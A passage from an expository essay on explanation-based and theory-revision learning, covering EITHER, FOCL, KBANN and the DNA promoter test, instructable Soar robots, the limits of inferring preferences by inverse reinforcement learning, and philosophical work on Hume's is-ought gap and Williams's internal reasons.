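(1/ε) × ln(1/δ) + V/ε
```

Here V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how many hypotheses the learner can express. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the hypotheses could divide into positive and negative in every possible way. If every feature were yes-or-no and the learner could use any combination of them, eleven features would give V = 2^11 = 2,048, and three would give V = 8.

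However, IOU never corrects the theory, so it works only if the theory is too general but otherwise correct. It also assumes that the explained and unexplained parts of the concept use different features. If cups also had to be wider than drinking vessels in general, IOU could not learn this, because it would already have removed width from the descriptions.

### When the rules themselves are wrong

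If a theory contains false rules, the learner has to decide which of them to change. A wrong conclusion usually depends on several rules, and changing any one of them might prevent it. *Improving Shared Rules in Multiple Category Domain Theories* (Ourston and Mooney, 1991) describes EITHER, a program that looks for the smallest repair.

EITHER starts by trying to prove the category of every training example. If it cannot prove some of them, its rules are too strict, so it finds the smallest set of low-level rules that accounts for the failures and removes conditions from those rules. If it proves that some examples belong to the wrong category, its rules are too loose, and it looks for the smallest set of rules whose removal would block the false proofs. If a change goes too far, EITHER uses ID3 to learn a more careful rule from the examples involved. It also checks whether changing a more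 general rule would be simpler.

Ourston and Mooney tested this on a theory of animals to which they had added several faults, such as a requirement that mammals have legs. They trained EITHER on seven kinds of animal, including dolphins, bats and ostriches, and tested it on five others, including whales and penguins. Its accuracy on the new kinds rose to about 85%, averaged over 20 random selections of examples. Training on dolphins had led it to drop the requirement for legs, so it could recognize whales. An inductive learner without a theory would have scored zero, because it would never have encountered a whale or been told that the category existed.

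This kind of transfer is possible only because the theory contains a general concept of a mammal that several animals share. However, Ourston and Mooney generated their examples from the correct theory and introduced the faults themselves, so a small correct repair always existed.

The program FOCL decides at each step whether to use the theory or the examples. In *Detecting and Correcting Errors in Rule-Based Expert Systems*, Pazzani and Brunk (1990) applied it to a set of rules for deciding which students need not yet repay a loan. They planted four errors in the rules and supplied the records of 48 students, half of whom owed a payment. The faulty rules gave the right answer for 32 of the 48.

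FOCL builds a definition one condition at a time. It scores each condition by its information gain, which is roughly how well it separates the remaining positive examples from the negative ones. It uses conditions from the theory as long as they have a positive score, and otherwise searches through all the conditions it can express. In the loan example, the first four rules came from the theory alone. The theory's next rule, about continuous enrolment, excused 13 students who had to pay, so FOCL searched for another condition and found that the student must never have left school. Nothing else in the theory was useful after that, and FOCL found by induction alone that disabled students and unemployed students also owed nothing.

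A companion program turns these findings into suggested repairs to the original rules, but a person must approve them. In the loan example, it found three possible places for the unemployment rule, and the user chose to put it under financial hardship. All three would excuse the same students, so the examples could not show which was right.

### A test on DNA promoters

The researchers planted the errors in both of these tests. The field's best-known test used an expert theory that already had faults. The task is to recognize promoters from the DNA sequence alone. A promoter is a stretch of DNA where a protein, RNA polymerase, attaches and begins to copy the neighbouring gene. Mooney's *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement* describes the data as 106 sequences, half of them promoters, each a string of 57 letters drawn from A, G, T and C.

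The expert theory has 11 rules with 76 conditions in all. It requires the protein to make contact at two sites, about 35 and 10 positions before the start of the gene, and lists the exact letters each site should contain. These rules are so strict that none of the 53 promoters satisfies them, so the theory classifies every sequence as a non-promoter and is right half the time. EBG could not complete a single derivation with this theory, so it would learn nothing.

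Mooney compared five programs that revise this theory with two that learn from the examples alone, ID3 and a neural network trained by backpropagation. Backpropagation adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce its errors. He divided the sequences into training and test sets, trained each program on larger and larger parts of the training set, and measured its accuracy on the test set. He averaged the results over 25 random divisions. The programs that started from the theory generally did better than the other two. After 100 training examples, EITHER was about 80% accurate, 30 percentage points better than the original theory.

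Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990) introduced another reviser, KBANN, in *Refinement Of Approximate Domain Theories By Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. KBANN translates the theory's rules into a neural network, so the theory determines the network's structure and initial connection strengths. Training on examples then adjusts those strengths. A later article by Towell and Shavlik adds a step that extracts corrected rules from the trained network. Vidal's *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning* reports that an ordinary network misclassified 8 of the 106 sequences and KBANN 4.

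| Method | Uses the expert theory | Uses examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | yes | no | 50% |
| EITHER | yes | yes | about 80% |
| Ordinary neural network | no | yes | 92% |
| KBANN | yes | yes | 96% |

The result for EITHER comes from Mooney's comparison and those for the two networks from Vidal's lecture, so the differences between them are only approximate. KBANN's advantage over the ordinary network is only four sequences. Still, it is striking that the theory helped at all, since it could not prove a single promoter.

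EITHER did worse even than a network with no theory. Mooney attributes this to the form of EITHER's rules. A protein can attach to a promoter if enough hydrogen bonds form, and it doesn't matter much which ones. Each of EITHER's rules must list its conditions exactly, so if any four of six bonds were enough, the program would need 15 rules. A network can add up the evidence instead. When Mooney's group redesigned EITHER to allow rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions", its accuracy became similar to KBANN's. So the original theory had identified useful conditions but combined them too strictly, and EITHER could not express the repair compactly.

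### From a limit to a bias

Premise 1 is false for all of these learners. As Rajamoney points out, revising a theory changes its deductive closure, so the learner learns at the knowledge level. The closure of the original theory, Cn(T), then no longer limits what the learner can conclude. In the promoter test, Cn(T) contained no way of recognizing any of the promoters, but KBANN still learned to recognize most of them.

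The theory now works as a bias, as Ellman described it, and makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. The strength of the bias depends on the method. Wyl2 and IOU can only narrow a concept that the theory already defines. EITHER can change any rule but is biased toward the smallest change, and KBANN can adjust every connection in its network but starts from the theory. A learner with more freedom can correct more serious faults but tends to need more examples.

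A repair can fit all the examples and still be wrong. Mooney and Ourston (1994), in *A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement*, guarantee that the theory EITHER produces will fit its training data, but several different repairs can fit equally well, as with the loan rules. The learner then chooses among them by simplicity or another preference its designers gave it.

The right repair may also be missing from the options. In Rajamoney and DeJong's still example, the program considers three possibilities, and it would take a mixture in the second container to mean that alcohol and water have the same boiling point. In a real still, alcohol boils at a lower temperature than water, but the vapour contains both liquids and is richer in alcohol than the original mixture. If the program tested the liquid, it would correctly find a mixture and then accept the wrong derivation. To avoid this,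 it would need to consider that two liquids with different boiling points can evaporate together.

The kitchen robot could learn the missing rule about burns because it already had a way to describe hot contents. If its sensors and rules did not represent temperature, it could not form that rule from any number of examples. It would have to separate the kettles from the jugs by some other feature, such as being made of steel, until an example contradicted that distinction. Even with the right vocabulary, it might need several requests to find the rule, and the baby could be hurt in the meantime.

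## What the learner gains when the teacher states a new fact

Programs such as EITHER and KBANN revise a faulty theory by working through many examples. A teacher who can talk can state the missing rule or fact, which is quicker. This makes Premise 3 false, because it assumes that the teacher's words add nothing to T. The Prolog database is the simplest case, but its user enters each fact in the form the program stores. People who instruct a robot speak in ordinary sentences, leave out most of what they know, and do not always give a reason.

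### A robot that takes instructions in English

*Flexibly Instructable Agents*, by Huffman and Laird, describes Instructo-Soar, a program from the mid-1990s that learns from instructions in English. It controls a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, an electromagnet, a light and two buttons. The robot starts with a few basic actions, such as moving to a table, raising or lowering its arm, and opening or closing its hand. Its theory covers some effects of these actions but has no rule connecting the buttons with the light or the magnet with metal. The robot also cannot pick anything up yet.

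The program runs on Soar, a general architecture for problem solving. When Soar cannot settle a decision with its existing rules, it treats the decision as a separate problem, works on it, and stores a new rule that summarizes the reasoning. This process, called chunking, is a form of EBL.

Instructo-Soar builds its derivations by simulation. It first determines whether an instruction applies to the present situation or an imagined one (as in "If the light is on, push the button"). It then simulates the instructed action in that situation, along with any known later steps. If the simulation reaches the goal, that sequence of events is the derivation, which Soar generalizes into a rule.

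The learner's rule can differ a good deal from what the teacher said. In one of Huffman and Laird's illustrations, a person who wants a robot to hold open an office door tells it to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. The object doesn't have to be red or a block, but it must be heavy enough to hold the door, say more than five pounds. The learner should therefore leave colour and object type out of its rule and include weight, which the teacher didn't mention. It can do this only if its theory relates weight to holding a door open.

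### Four responses to an incomplete derivation

If the simulation does not reach the goal, some rule or fact is missing. Huffman and Laird list four things that a learner can then do:

- delay the derivation, and store the instruction as it stands until the learner has acquired the missing knowledge;
- infer the missing knowledge and complete the derivation with it;
- ask the teacher, and complete the derivation with the answer;
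- abandon the derivation and guess a rule directly from the instruction by simple induction.

Earlier programs used one of these responses, or tried several in a fixed order. But an incomplete derivation doesn't show which piece of knowledge is missing or whether the learner will acquire it later. Instructo-Soar chooses among the four based on the form of the instruction and its place in the dialogue.

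The robot delays working out the reasons for its instructions when someone is teaching it a new task. When told to pick up the red block, it asks for instructions, and the person takes it through the steps. The robot moves to the yellow table, raises its arm, moves the arm above the block, lowers it, closes its hand and raises the arm again. It cannot yet derive why it should go to the yellow table, because it does not know what "picking up" is supposed to achieve, so it memorizes the steps.

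When the person says the task is finished, the program guesses that the goal is everything that has changed since the start. The robot is at a table and holding the block, and the hand and block are both in the air. The person can correct this guess, for instance by telling the robot that it need not end up at the yellow table. The program can then go back and derive each step. From "Move to the yellow table" it learns to move to whichever table the wanted object is on, provided that the object is small and the gripper is open. This rule no longer mentions the table's colour, and its two conditions come from the theory, since the gripper can hold only small objects.

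Before this derivation, the robot could only repeat exactly the same task. Afterwards it can pick up a green block from another table.

This kind of learning produces many rules. In a scenario of 100 instructions that covered almost everything the program could do, it stored about 4,700 new rules, or 47 per instruction. A robot that learned at this rate for years might well run into Minton's utility problem.

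### "Trust me" and "Green blocks are explosive"

Asking why is the response that matters most for explanations. Suppose a person tells the robot never to grasp green blocks. The instruction gives no goal, so the program uses a default goal that Huffman and Laird call "maintaining happiness". It simulates grasping a green block and finds nothing wrong with the result, so it cannot derive the ban and asks why.

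If the person answers "Trust me", the program has to fill the gap by itself. It can infer that the result of the grasp must be bad, because the person has forbidden the action, but it has no information about what makes the result bad. It therefore takes the whole imagined state as the thing to avoid:

```
the robot is holding a block, and the block is green
    →  the state is bad
```

The robot derives the ban from the teacher's fact and stores a rule against grasping green blocks. It has gained knowledge, since nothing in its theory implied that green blocks were a problem, but the new rule covers no more than the teacher's sentence did.

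If the person answers "Green blocks are explosive", the program turns the sentence directly into a rule and adds it to the theory. The theory already contains the information that touching an explosive object may cause an explosion, which is a bad result. The derivation now succeeds:

```
do not grasp green blocks
└─ grasping a green block may cause an explosion, which is bad
   ├─ green blocks are explosive            (the teacher's new fact)
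   └─ touching an explosive object
      may cause an explosion                (already in the theory)
```

When Soar generalizes this derivation, it leaves out the colour, and the robot learns to avoid grasping any highly explosive object. If the person later mentions that blue blocks are explosive, the robot will avoid grasping those too, without being told not to.

The two robots differ partly in speed. The robot that heard "Trust me" also had the rule about touching explosives, so once it was told that blue blocks were explosive, it could in principle work out that it should leave them alone. But it has no stored rule that immediately rules out touching them, and Instructo-Soar does not simulate every action before taking it. At the knowledge level, the robots differ in what they can conclude about green blocks, because only the second has the fact that they are explosive. If its theory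 also contained a rule about keeping explosives away from heat, it could conclude that it should not push a green block towards a heater, while the first robot would have no reason to avoid doing so.

The rule about touching explosives is a connecting premise, a rule the learner must already hold to get from a newly stated fact to the conclusion. The person did not state it, presumably because it seemed too obvious. Without it, the robot would store the fact that green blocks are explosive, simulate the grasp again and still find nothing wrong, so it could not explain the ban.

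Even with the connecting premise, the robot may not draw the conclusion in time. A person can lead it through the separate steps of grasping an explosive block without using the word "grasp". The robot closes its gripper around the block, recognizes that the resulting state is bad, and opens the gripper again. It learns not to close its gripper around explosive objects only after these steps, which would be too late with real explosives. Huffman and Laird could have made the program work out in advance every action that might lead to a bad state, but it would have had to reason through a huge number of situations.

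### The red button

A person may also imply a fact without stating it. In another dialogue, the person tells the robot, "To turn on the light, push the red button." The robot has already learned how to push buttons, but its theory does not connect any button with the light. It simulates pushing the red button, and the simulated light stays off.

This time the program infers the missing rule. The instruction names one action and one goal, so the program assumes that the action brings about the goal. Huffman and Laird cite DiEugenio's finding that this assumption holds for 95% of naturally occurring instructions of the form "To do X, do Y". The program asks the person to confirm that pushing the button causes the light to come on. It then guesses at the conditions, and proposes that the light must be off and that the light and the button must be on the same table. It leaves out the button's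 colour, although the instruction mentioned it, and the person has to point out that the button must be red. The result is:

```
the button is red, the light is off, and both are on the same table
    →  pushing the button turns the light on
```

With this rule in the theory, the simulation succeeds, and the robot learns to push the red button when its goal is to turn on the light.

*Knowledge-directed Adaptation in Multi-level Agents* (Laird, Pearson and Huffman, 1996) describes a later version that does not ask for confirmation. After the same instruction, it concludes that any button on the same table as a light will turn the light on. Asked to turn on the light, it may push the green button. When nothing happens, it tries other plans until it pushes the red one, and then it has to decide which difference between the buttons mattered. The green button is also further to the right, so either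 colour or position could explain the result.

The person can settle this by saying "Think about color." Like the hint about tungsten, the remark directs the learner's search without stating a fact about lights or buttons. It helps only because the robot can already represent color. The robot still does not learn the real cause. Laird and colleagues point out that the red button works because it is electrically connected to the light, and that the robot would need a deeper theory to determine this. If someone repainted the button, the rule would fail and the robot could not derive why.

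### The same instructions with less background knowledge

To find out how much Instructo-Soar's learning depends on its theory, Huffman and Laird removed the theory's knowledge of secondary effects and again taught the robot to pick up a block. The theory still contained the rule that closing the hand makes the hand closed, but not the rule that closing it around a block means the robot is holding the block.

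The robot could still follow the instructions, and the real (simulated) block still came up with the hand. But when the program later tried to derive why the steps worked, the block in its own simulation stayed on the table. The program does not try to infer the missing rule in such cases, because the procedure has several steps and the fault could lie in any of them. So it abandons the derivation and guesses a rule for each step from two simple heuristics:

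1. Include any short chain of relations that links the objects in the instruction to the objects in the goal. For "Move to the yellow table", the link is that the red block is on the yellow table.
2. Include the fact that the action has not yet had its main effects, in this case that the robot is not yet at the table.

The program learns to move to a table when its goal is to pick up a block on that table. This rule resembles the one that the full theory produced, but it is too narrow because it applies only to blocks, while the gripper can pick up any small object. It is also too broad because it includes blocks too large for the gripper. The program shows its guesses to the person, who can correct them, but that takes further instruction.

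The teacher used the same words in both runs, and only the robot's theory differed. With less theory, the robot learned a worse rule. This is a single example in a very simple setting, and Huffman and Laird admit that their inductive heuristics are not very powerful, so a better inductive method might have done more with the same instructions. Still, they cite research by Kieras and Bovair in which people also learned less well from procedural instructions when they lacked knowledge of the subject.

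The program also abandons a derivation if it cannot predict when it might learn the knowledge it lacks. For example, while teaching the robot to grasp a blue block that is not metal, a person may add, "If the blue block is metal, then pick up the magnet." The remaining steps of the lesson will not involve the magnet, so the program cannot tell when it might learn how grasping with a magnet works. It therefore guesses the rule at once and asks the person to check it.

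### Correcting a theory by pointing at a feature

In these dialogues the robot's theory was incomplete, but what it contained was true. *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* (Laird, Hucka and colleagues, 1990) presents a method that also lets a person correct a wrong theory, and demonstrates it with real blocks, a Puma robot arm and a camera.

In *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*, Laird, Yager and colleagues describe how Robo-Soar, a robot with the same kind of equipment, learns to handle a new shape. Its theory is adequate for cubes, which the gripper can pick up in either of two orientations. The new block is a triangular prism, which the gripper can lift only by its vertical faces. From above, the prism looks like a cube with a line down the middle. The robot closes its gripper on the sloping sides, raises its arm, moves it out of the camera's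 view and detects that the block is still on the table. Without help, it would repeat the attempt indefinitely, because its theory predicts success each time.

Robo-Soar's remedy is to stop relying on its stored rules after a failure and reconsider each decision with a person's help. It would not be enough for the person to tell the robot to rotate its gripper, because the old rule in favour of approaching the block would still be there. Nor would it be enough to mark "approach" as a mistake, since the robot would then avoid approaching blocks of any kind. The person also has to point out the features that matter, which are the orientation of the gripper and the line on the block. The robot then learns this rule:

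```
the gripper is above a block, and the gripper's orientation
differs from the line on the block
    →  rotating is better than approaching
```

The old rule stays in memory unchanged, because chunking only adds rules. Laird's *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* describes the general idea as correcting decisions instead of long-term knowledge.

Nobody tells the robot why the line matters. Its designers considered giving it a theory of inclined planes, friction and grippers so that it could work this out, but such knowledge is often difficult to obtain, and it is hard to know how much a robot would need. Instead, a person tells the robot that the line is relevant. Laird and colleagues call their 1990 method "completely analytic" because it learns only through Soar's chunking, whereas the paper on Robo-Soar describes a combination of analytic and empirical learning. The second description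 seems more accurate for the prism. Chunking does summarize the reasoning deductively, but one step in that reasoning is the person's judgment that the line is relevant, which the robot's theory did not imply.

### What a teacher's choice adds

A teacher can add to the learner's knowledge by choosing one option over another, without stating any fact. Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg's (1985) chip-design program, LEAP, learns this way when it treats an expert's legal steps as good ones. Dietterich calls this an "inductive leap".

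The designers could not remove the leap by adding to the theory the premise that whatever the expert chooses is good. With that premise, the expert's choice would be a new fact, like the fact that Homer is a man, and it would follow that this step is good for this circuit. But LEAP prefers a whole class of steps, which it gets from the proof that the step is legal. The proof keeps the features that make the step legal, which may not be the ones that make it good. Suppose the expert chose an arrangement because the chip was short of space. If space plays no part in the proof of legality, LEAP will drop it as irrelevant and prefer the same arrangement on a chip with plenty of space, where the expert would have chosen a faster one.

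The kitchen robot could make a similar mistake. If its theory could show only that the flask holds tea, it might take the parent's choice as a sign that vessels that hold tea, including the kettle, are good ones to bring.

Instructo-Soar has the same gap. If someone has taught it to pick up metal blocks with either the magnet or the gripper, it prompts the person to say which action to prefer. It can derive why the preferred action works, but not why it is better than the other. Huffman and Laird note that such preferences often depend on wider considerations, such as reaching the goal faster or with fewer resources, and they leave this problem for further research. A reason like "because the baby is in the room" helps by directing the learner to a difference between the options, but the learner still needs a theory in which that difference matters.

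### The limit with the teacher's words included

Once premise 3 fails, Cn(T) is no longer the upper limit for a deductive learner. Neither Huffman and Laird nor Dietterich puts the new limit into a formula, but their cases suggest one, proposed here for the first time in this form. Let w stand for what the learner takes the teacher's words to say. The learner can then reach:

```
Cn(T + w)
```

If w already follows from T, adding it leaves Cn(T) unchanged and the original argument holds, as with the kitchen robot that had already noticed the baby. If w does not follow from T, adding it raises the limit on what the learner can learn.

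In the formula, w is what the learner takes the words to say, which may not be what the teacher meant. Dietterich observes that perception always involves interpretation, so two systems may interpret the same input very differently. There is also no sharp line between interpreting a sentence and guessing beyond it. When Instructo-Soar is given the sentence "To turn on the light, push the red button", the claim that pushing the button causes the light to come on could count as part of w or as an inference the program adds. A learner that makes inductive guesses can go beyond Cn(T + w), just as it could go beyond Cn(T).

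A standard result in logic, the deduction theorem, makes the role of connecting premises precise. For any conclusion c:

```
c is in Cn(T + w)   exactly when   "if w, then c" is in Cn(T)
```

The learner can draw a conclusion from a new fact only if its theory already implied that the conclusion would hold if the fact were true. Before anyone mentioned green blocks, the robot's theory implied that grasping one might cause an explosion if green blocks were explosive. The teacher then told the robot that they are. So the theory still limits what the learner can learn, but in a different way, by determining in advance what the learner could conclude from each new fact.

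A teacher can also state the connecting premise, or even the conclusion. If the robot had no rule about touching explosives, the person could add that explosives may go off when touched. This makes w larger, but the theorem applies to the larger w too. The robot would still need to connect an explosion with something it is supposed to avoid.

The learner also needs a vocabulary that can represent w. Huffman and Laird require a robot to understand only the parts of an instruction that it can represent. A teacher can extend the vocabulary using terms the robot already has. For example, the robot can learn what "stuck to" means from the statement that a powered magnet directly above a metal block is stuck to the block. This would not work for a robot that could not represent metal. Similarly, the person could point Robo-Soar to the line on the prism only because its vision system already detected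 the line.

Finally, the learner needs a reason to believe the teacher. If w is false, Cn(T + w) contains false conclusions along with the true ones. If w contradicts T, the formula no longer sets any limit, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The learner then has to decide whether to give up w or T. Instructo-Soar cannot do this, since it does not explicitly check whether new knowledge is consistent with old and cannot recover from faulty instruction. It cannot even learn a general rule and then an exception, such as "Never grasp red blocks" followed by permission to grasp the ones with safety signs.

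*Learning General Search Control from Outside Guidance* describes an earlier, more cautious program, also based on Soar, that treats a piece of advice as a claim and tries to verify it. In doing so, the program learns the general conditions under which the advice applies and protects itself against bad advice. But if it can verify the advice from its own theory, the advice adds nothing to Cn(T). To gain a new premise from a teacher, a learner has to accept something it can't derive, on some other basis such as the teacher's past reliability.

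The learner can also act on what it has heard and observe the result. The 1996 version of Instructo-Soar does this when someone gives it advice while it is recovering from an error. It tries the suggested plan and, if the plan fails, continues its search. Such a test does little harm when the question is which button turns on a light, but testing whether green blocks are explosive would require the robot to grasp one and risk an explosion.

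## Why a goal is harder to explain than a fact

The people who taught Instructo-Soar and Robo-Soar mostly told them about blocks, buttons and grippers. When a person explains a goal, the learner may come to believe that the person wants something, or it may come to want it too. DeJong and Mooney's kidnapping story shows the difference. The kidnapper's plan relies on the belief that the father wants the victim back unhurt, but the kidnapper doesn't share that wish.

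### The kettle without the parent's wish

Take the kitchen robot again, and delete from its theory the rule that the parent wants the child unhurt. When the parent makes the same request, the robot gets this far:

```
the parent prefers the flask to the kettle
└─ the kettle leads to something the parent wants to avoid
   ├─ the kettle spills           (it is open, and its contents are hot)
   ├─ the spill burns the baby    (the baby is a child in the room)
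   └─ ?                           (no rule about what the parent wants)
```

The robot can predict the burn but cannot derive that the parent has a preference. Since it treats whatever it cannot derive as false, it would have concluded before the parent spoke that the parent did not mind which vessel it brought.

An experiment could in principle have taught the robot the rule about burns, but no experiment on kettles can teach it the rule it lacks now. The robot could measure how far boiling water splashes and how hot it must be to damage skin, but every result would be consistent with a parent who didn't care about burns. The robot has to get its evidence from what this parent says or does, or from what it knows about other parents.

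Logically, a missing premise about a goal is the same kind of gap as a missing premise about a fact. A theory that omits the parent's wishes does not imply that the parent has any, just as a theory that omits burns does not imply that hot water burns. The two gaps differ in where the learner can find the missing premise. Instructo-Soar never had to look for a missing premise about goals, because its theory already classed explosions as bad.

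### Inferring wants from behaviour

The robot might try to fill the gap by watching the parent. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers what an agent wants from what it does, and represents those wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine this function. The observer also has to assume something about the agent's planner, which is whatever turns wants into actions, including the agent's biases and mistakes.

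A small invented case shows the problem. The robot notices that the parent carries the flask when the baby is in the room and the kettle, which is quicker, when the baby is elsewhere. Here are two reward functions, R and its exact negative:

| Situation | Parent takes | Flask under R | Kettle under R | Flask under −R | Kettle under −R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby in the room | flask | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
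| Baby elsewhere | kettle | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A parent who has reward function R and always takes the better option behaves as the table shows. So does a parent who has −R, and so likes carrying boiling water near the baby, but always takes the worse option. Watching for longer doesn't help tell them apart, because the best choice under R is always the worst choice under −R. The parent might also have no wants at all, only a fixed habit. Any reward function fits any behaviour, since a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour anyway.

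Someone who only wants to predict what the parent will do can ignore these differences, but they matter for a robot that plans well and acts on the reward function it has inferred. If the robot inferred −R, it would bring the kettle whenever a baby was in the room.

When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The sensible account of the parent can be turned into the perverse one by adding two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward function. The two programs therefore have almost the same length, so we cannot use Occam's razor to choose between them.

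Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is more complex than some of its rivals, because it has to specify people's biases exactly. For instance, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. Complexity alone doesn't count against an account, since the laws of physics are complex too. The argument works only if the sensible account needs information that the behaviour does not contain. As evidence that it does, they note that people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The argument about minus signs does not depend on this conjecture.

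### Which assumptions are enough

An observer who could look inside the agent might do better. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing as if he holds that pair. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, given her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think she will lose, given his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether she calls when her chance of winning is high or when it is low. But this works only if variables with names like "chance of winning" represent what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain have no such names.

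People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, which they call "normative assumptions", about what others are likely to want and how sensibly others act. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. For an explanation-based learner, they would be part of the domain theory.

The parent could tell the robot, "I want the baby unhurt," which is quicker than waiting for it to infer the goal from the parent's behaviour. But speaking is also behaviour, and a parent who always chose the worst means to their ends would also choose the worst words. To learn from the sentence, the robot has to assume that the parent knows what they want and is trying to say so.

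Fairly simple assumptions can rule out the perverse account. If the robot assumes that the parent always takes the better option, the table immediately eliminates −R, although it does not show how much better each option is. A common alternative is to assume that people sometimes make mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. The standard version makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so that:

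```
P(flask) / P(kettle) = e^(R(flask) − R(kettle))
```

If the parent takes the flask on 99 out of 100 occasions when the baby is in the room, the robot calculates that the flask is better by ln 99, or about 4.6 units. But if a parent who cares just as much about the baby is tired and forgets that the baby is there on 30 occasions out of 100, the robot calculates a difference of ln(70/30), or about 0.8, and greatly underestimates how much the parent cares.

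Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how wrong such an assumption can be before it leads to wrong conclusions. For each of three standard models of behaviour, they work out what remains uncertain about the reward function and which departures from the model the inference can tolerate. They don't expect any model of human behaviour to be free of errors. They cite Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that a mistake about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic. For example, a robot that did not know the flask was in the dishwasher might take the parent's use of the kettle near the baby as a sign of indifference.

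### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's "is-ought problem". The comparison is a little loose, because what the parent wants is a matter of fact. Hume's problem arises more directly when a learner that already believes the parent wants the baby unhurt tries to conclude that it ought to protect the baby.

In his *Treatise* of 1739, Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Hume's law is the thesis that claims about what ought to be cannot follow from claims about what is. In 1960 Arthur Prior published apparent counterexamples to it. *Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden 2025), a review of a book by Gillian Russell, simplifies one of them. It uses the sentence "Tea-drinking is common in England,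 or all New Zealanders ought to be shot", called M here.

Let M be the sentence "Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot." M follows from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England, because an "or" sentence is true if either half is. M and the premise that tea-drinking is not common in England together imply that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If M is a moral claim, then a moral claim follows from a fact about tea. If M is not a moral claim, then a claim about who ought to be shot follows from two premises that are not moral.

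In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell answers Prior with a more exact version of the law. She uses models with a set of possible worlds, some of which count as ideal. "It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every ideal world. A sentence is normative if changing only which worlds are ideal could turn it from true to false. For example, "Tea-drinking is common in England" is not normative, because changing which worlds are ideal doesn't change how much tea people drink.

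Russell then proves that premises which are not normative imply a normative conclusion only if they guarantee that the conclusion stays true however the ideals change. Suppose they do not guarantee this. Then there is a model in which the premises are true and some change of ideals makes the conclusion false. The premises are still true after that change, because they do not depend on the ideals, so the conclusion does not follow from them.

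M is normative by this definition, because its truth depends on the ideals if tea-drinking is not common. The inference from tea-drinking to M falls under the exception, since M is then true whatever the ideals are. The inference to shooting New Zealanders is not a counterexample either, because its premises include M and are normative taken together. The exception also deals with an objection to an earlier version of the theory. In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, Vranas (2010) pointed out that "A is necessary" implies "A is obligatory". If A holds in every possible world, it holds in every ideal one, whichever ideals are chosen.

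Russell proves similar barriers between past and future, and between particular and universal claims. Pigden infers that Hume's law does not support the view that there are no facts about value. Nobody denies that there are facts about the future just because the past does not logically imply them.

So facts about kettles do not imply that the robot ought to protect the baby, and neither does the fact that the parent wants the baby unhurt. If its designers added the premise that the robot ought to do what the parent wants, the conclusion would follow. But a program can store "The robot ought to protect the baby" alongside "The kettle is steel" without acting on either.

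### Reasons and existing motives

Bernard Williams argues in *Internal and external reasons* that someone has a reason to do something only if they could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating from motives they already have. He counts loyalties, emotional reactions and unselfish projects as motives, along with ordinary desires. Deliberating can involve finding the means to an end, but also deciding what would make an evening entertaining, or imagining an outcome clearly enough to stop wanting it.

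On this view, new facts can change what a person has reason to do. Williams imagines someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. They think they have a reason to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it, but they don't. The explanation "That's petrol" would stop them, because they want gin and presumably don't want to be poisoned.

Williams takes his example of a reason that fails this test from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his own motives would lead him to enlist. His family might still insist that there is a reason for him to do so. Williams calls this an external reason, and thinks that claims that someone has such a reason are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

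Williams starts from the idea that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts. The family's claim could not by itself explain Owen's enlisting, because they think it is true whether or not he has any motive to enlist. Owen would have to come to believe it and acquire a new motive in the process. If he could reach that motive by reasoning from the motives he had before, the reason was already internal. Otherwise, Williams sees no rational way for him to arrive at it. The family's speeches might move him, but that would not show they had given him a reason.

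If every rational person wants to do whatever there is reason to do, Owen would only need to believe that there was a reason to enlist. Williams objects that this does not explain what Owen would then be believing.

Wang Huaping (2024) raises a more serious objection in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External reasons and ethical life"), arguing that conversion differs psychologically from deliberation and that the beliefs about reasons it produces can be enough to motivate people. On this view, the convert recognizes a fact about value and acts on it, so the reason is external. If Owen spent a month with his father's old regiment and came to see its life as honourable, he might say that he had failed to see a good reason for enlisting. Williams is vulnerable to this objection because he admits that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion.

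But even if Wang is right, conversion does little to help a learner that depends on derivation. Owen did not derive his new motive from anything he held before, and his family could not have relied on any argument to produce it. The same applies to other accounts of what a reason is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* mentions John McDowell's suggestion that a person's reasons depend on what would motivate them if they were ideally virtuous. By that standard, a robot might have a reason to protect the baby, but it could know that it has this reason and still not have the goal of protecting the baby.

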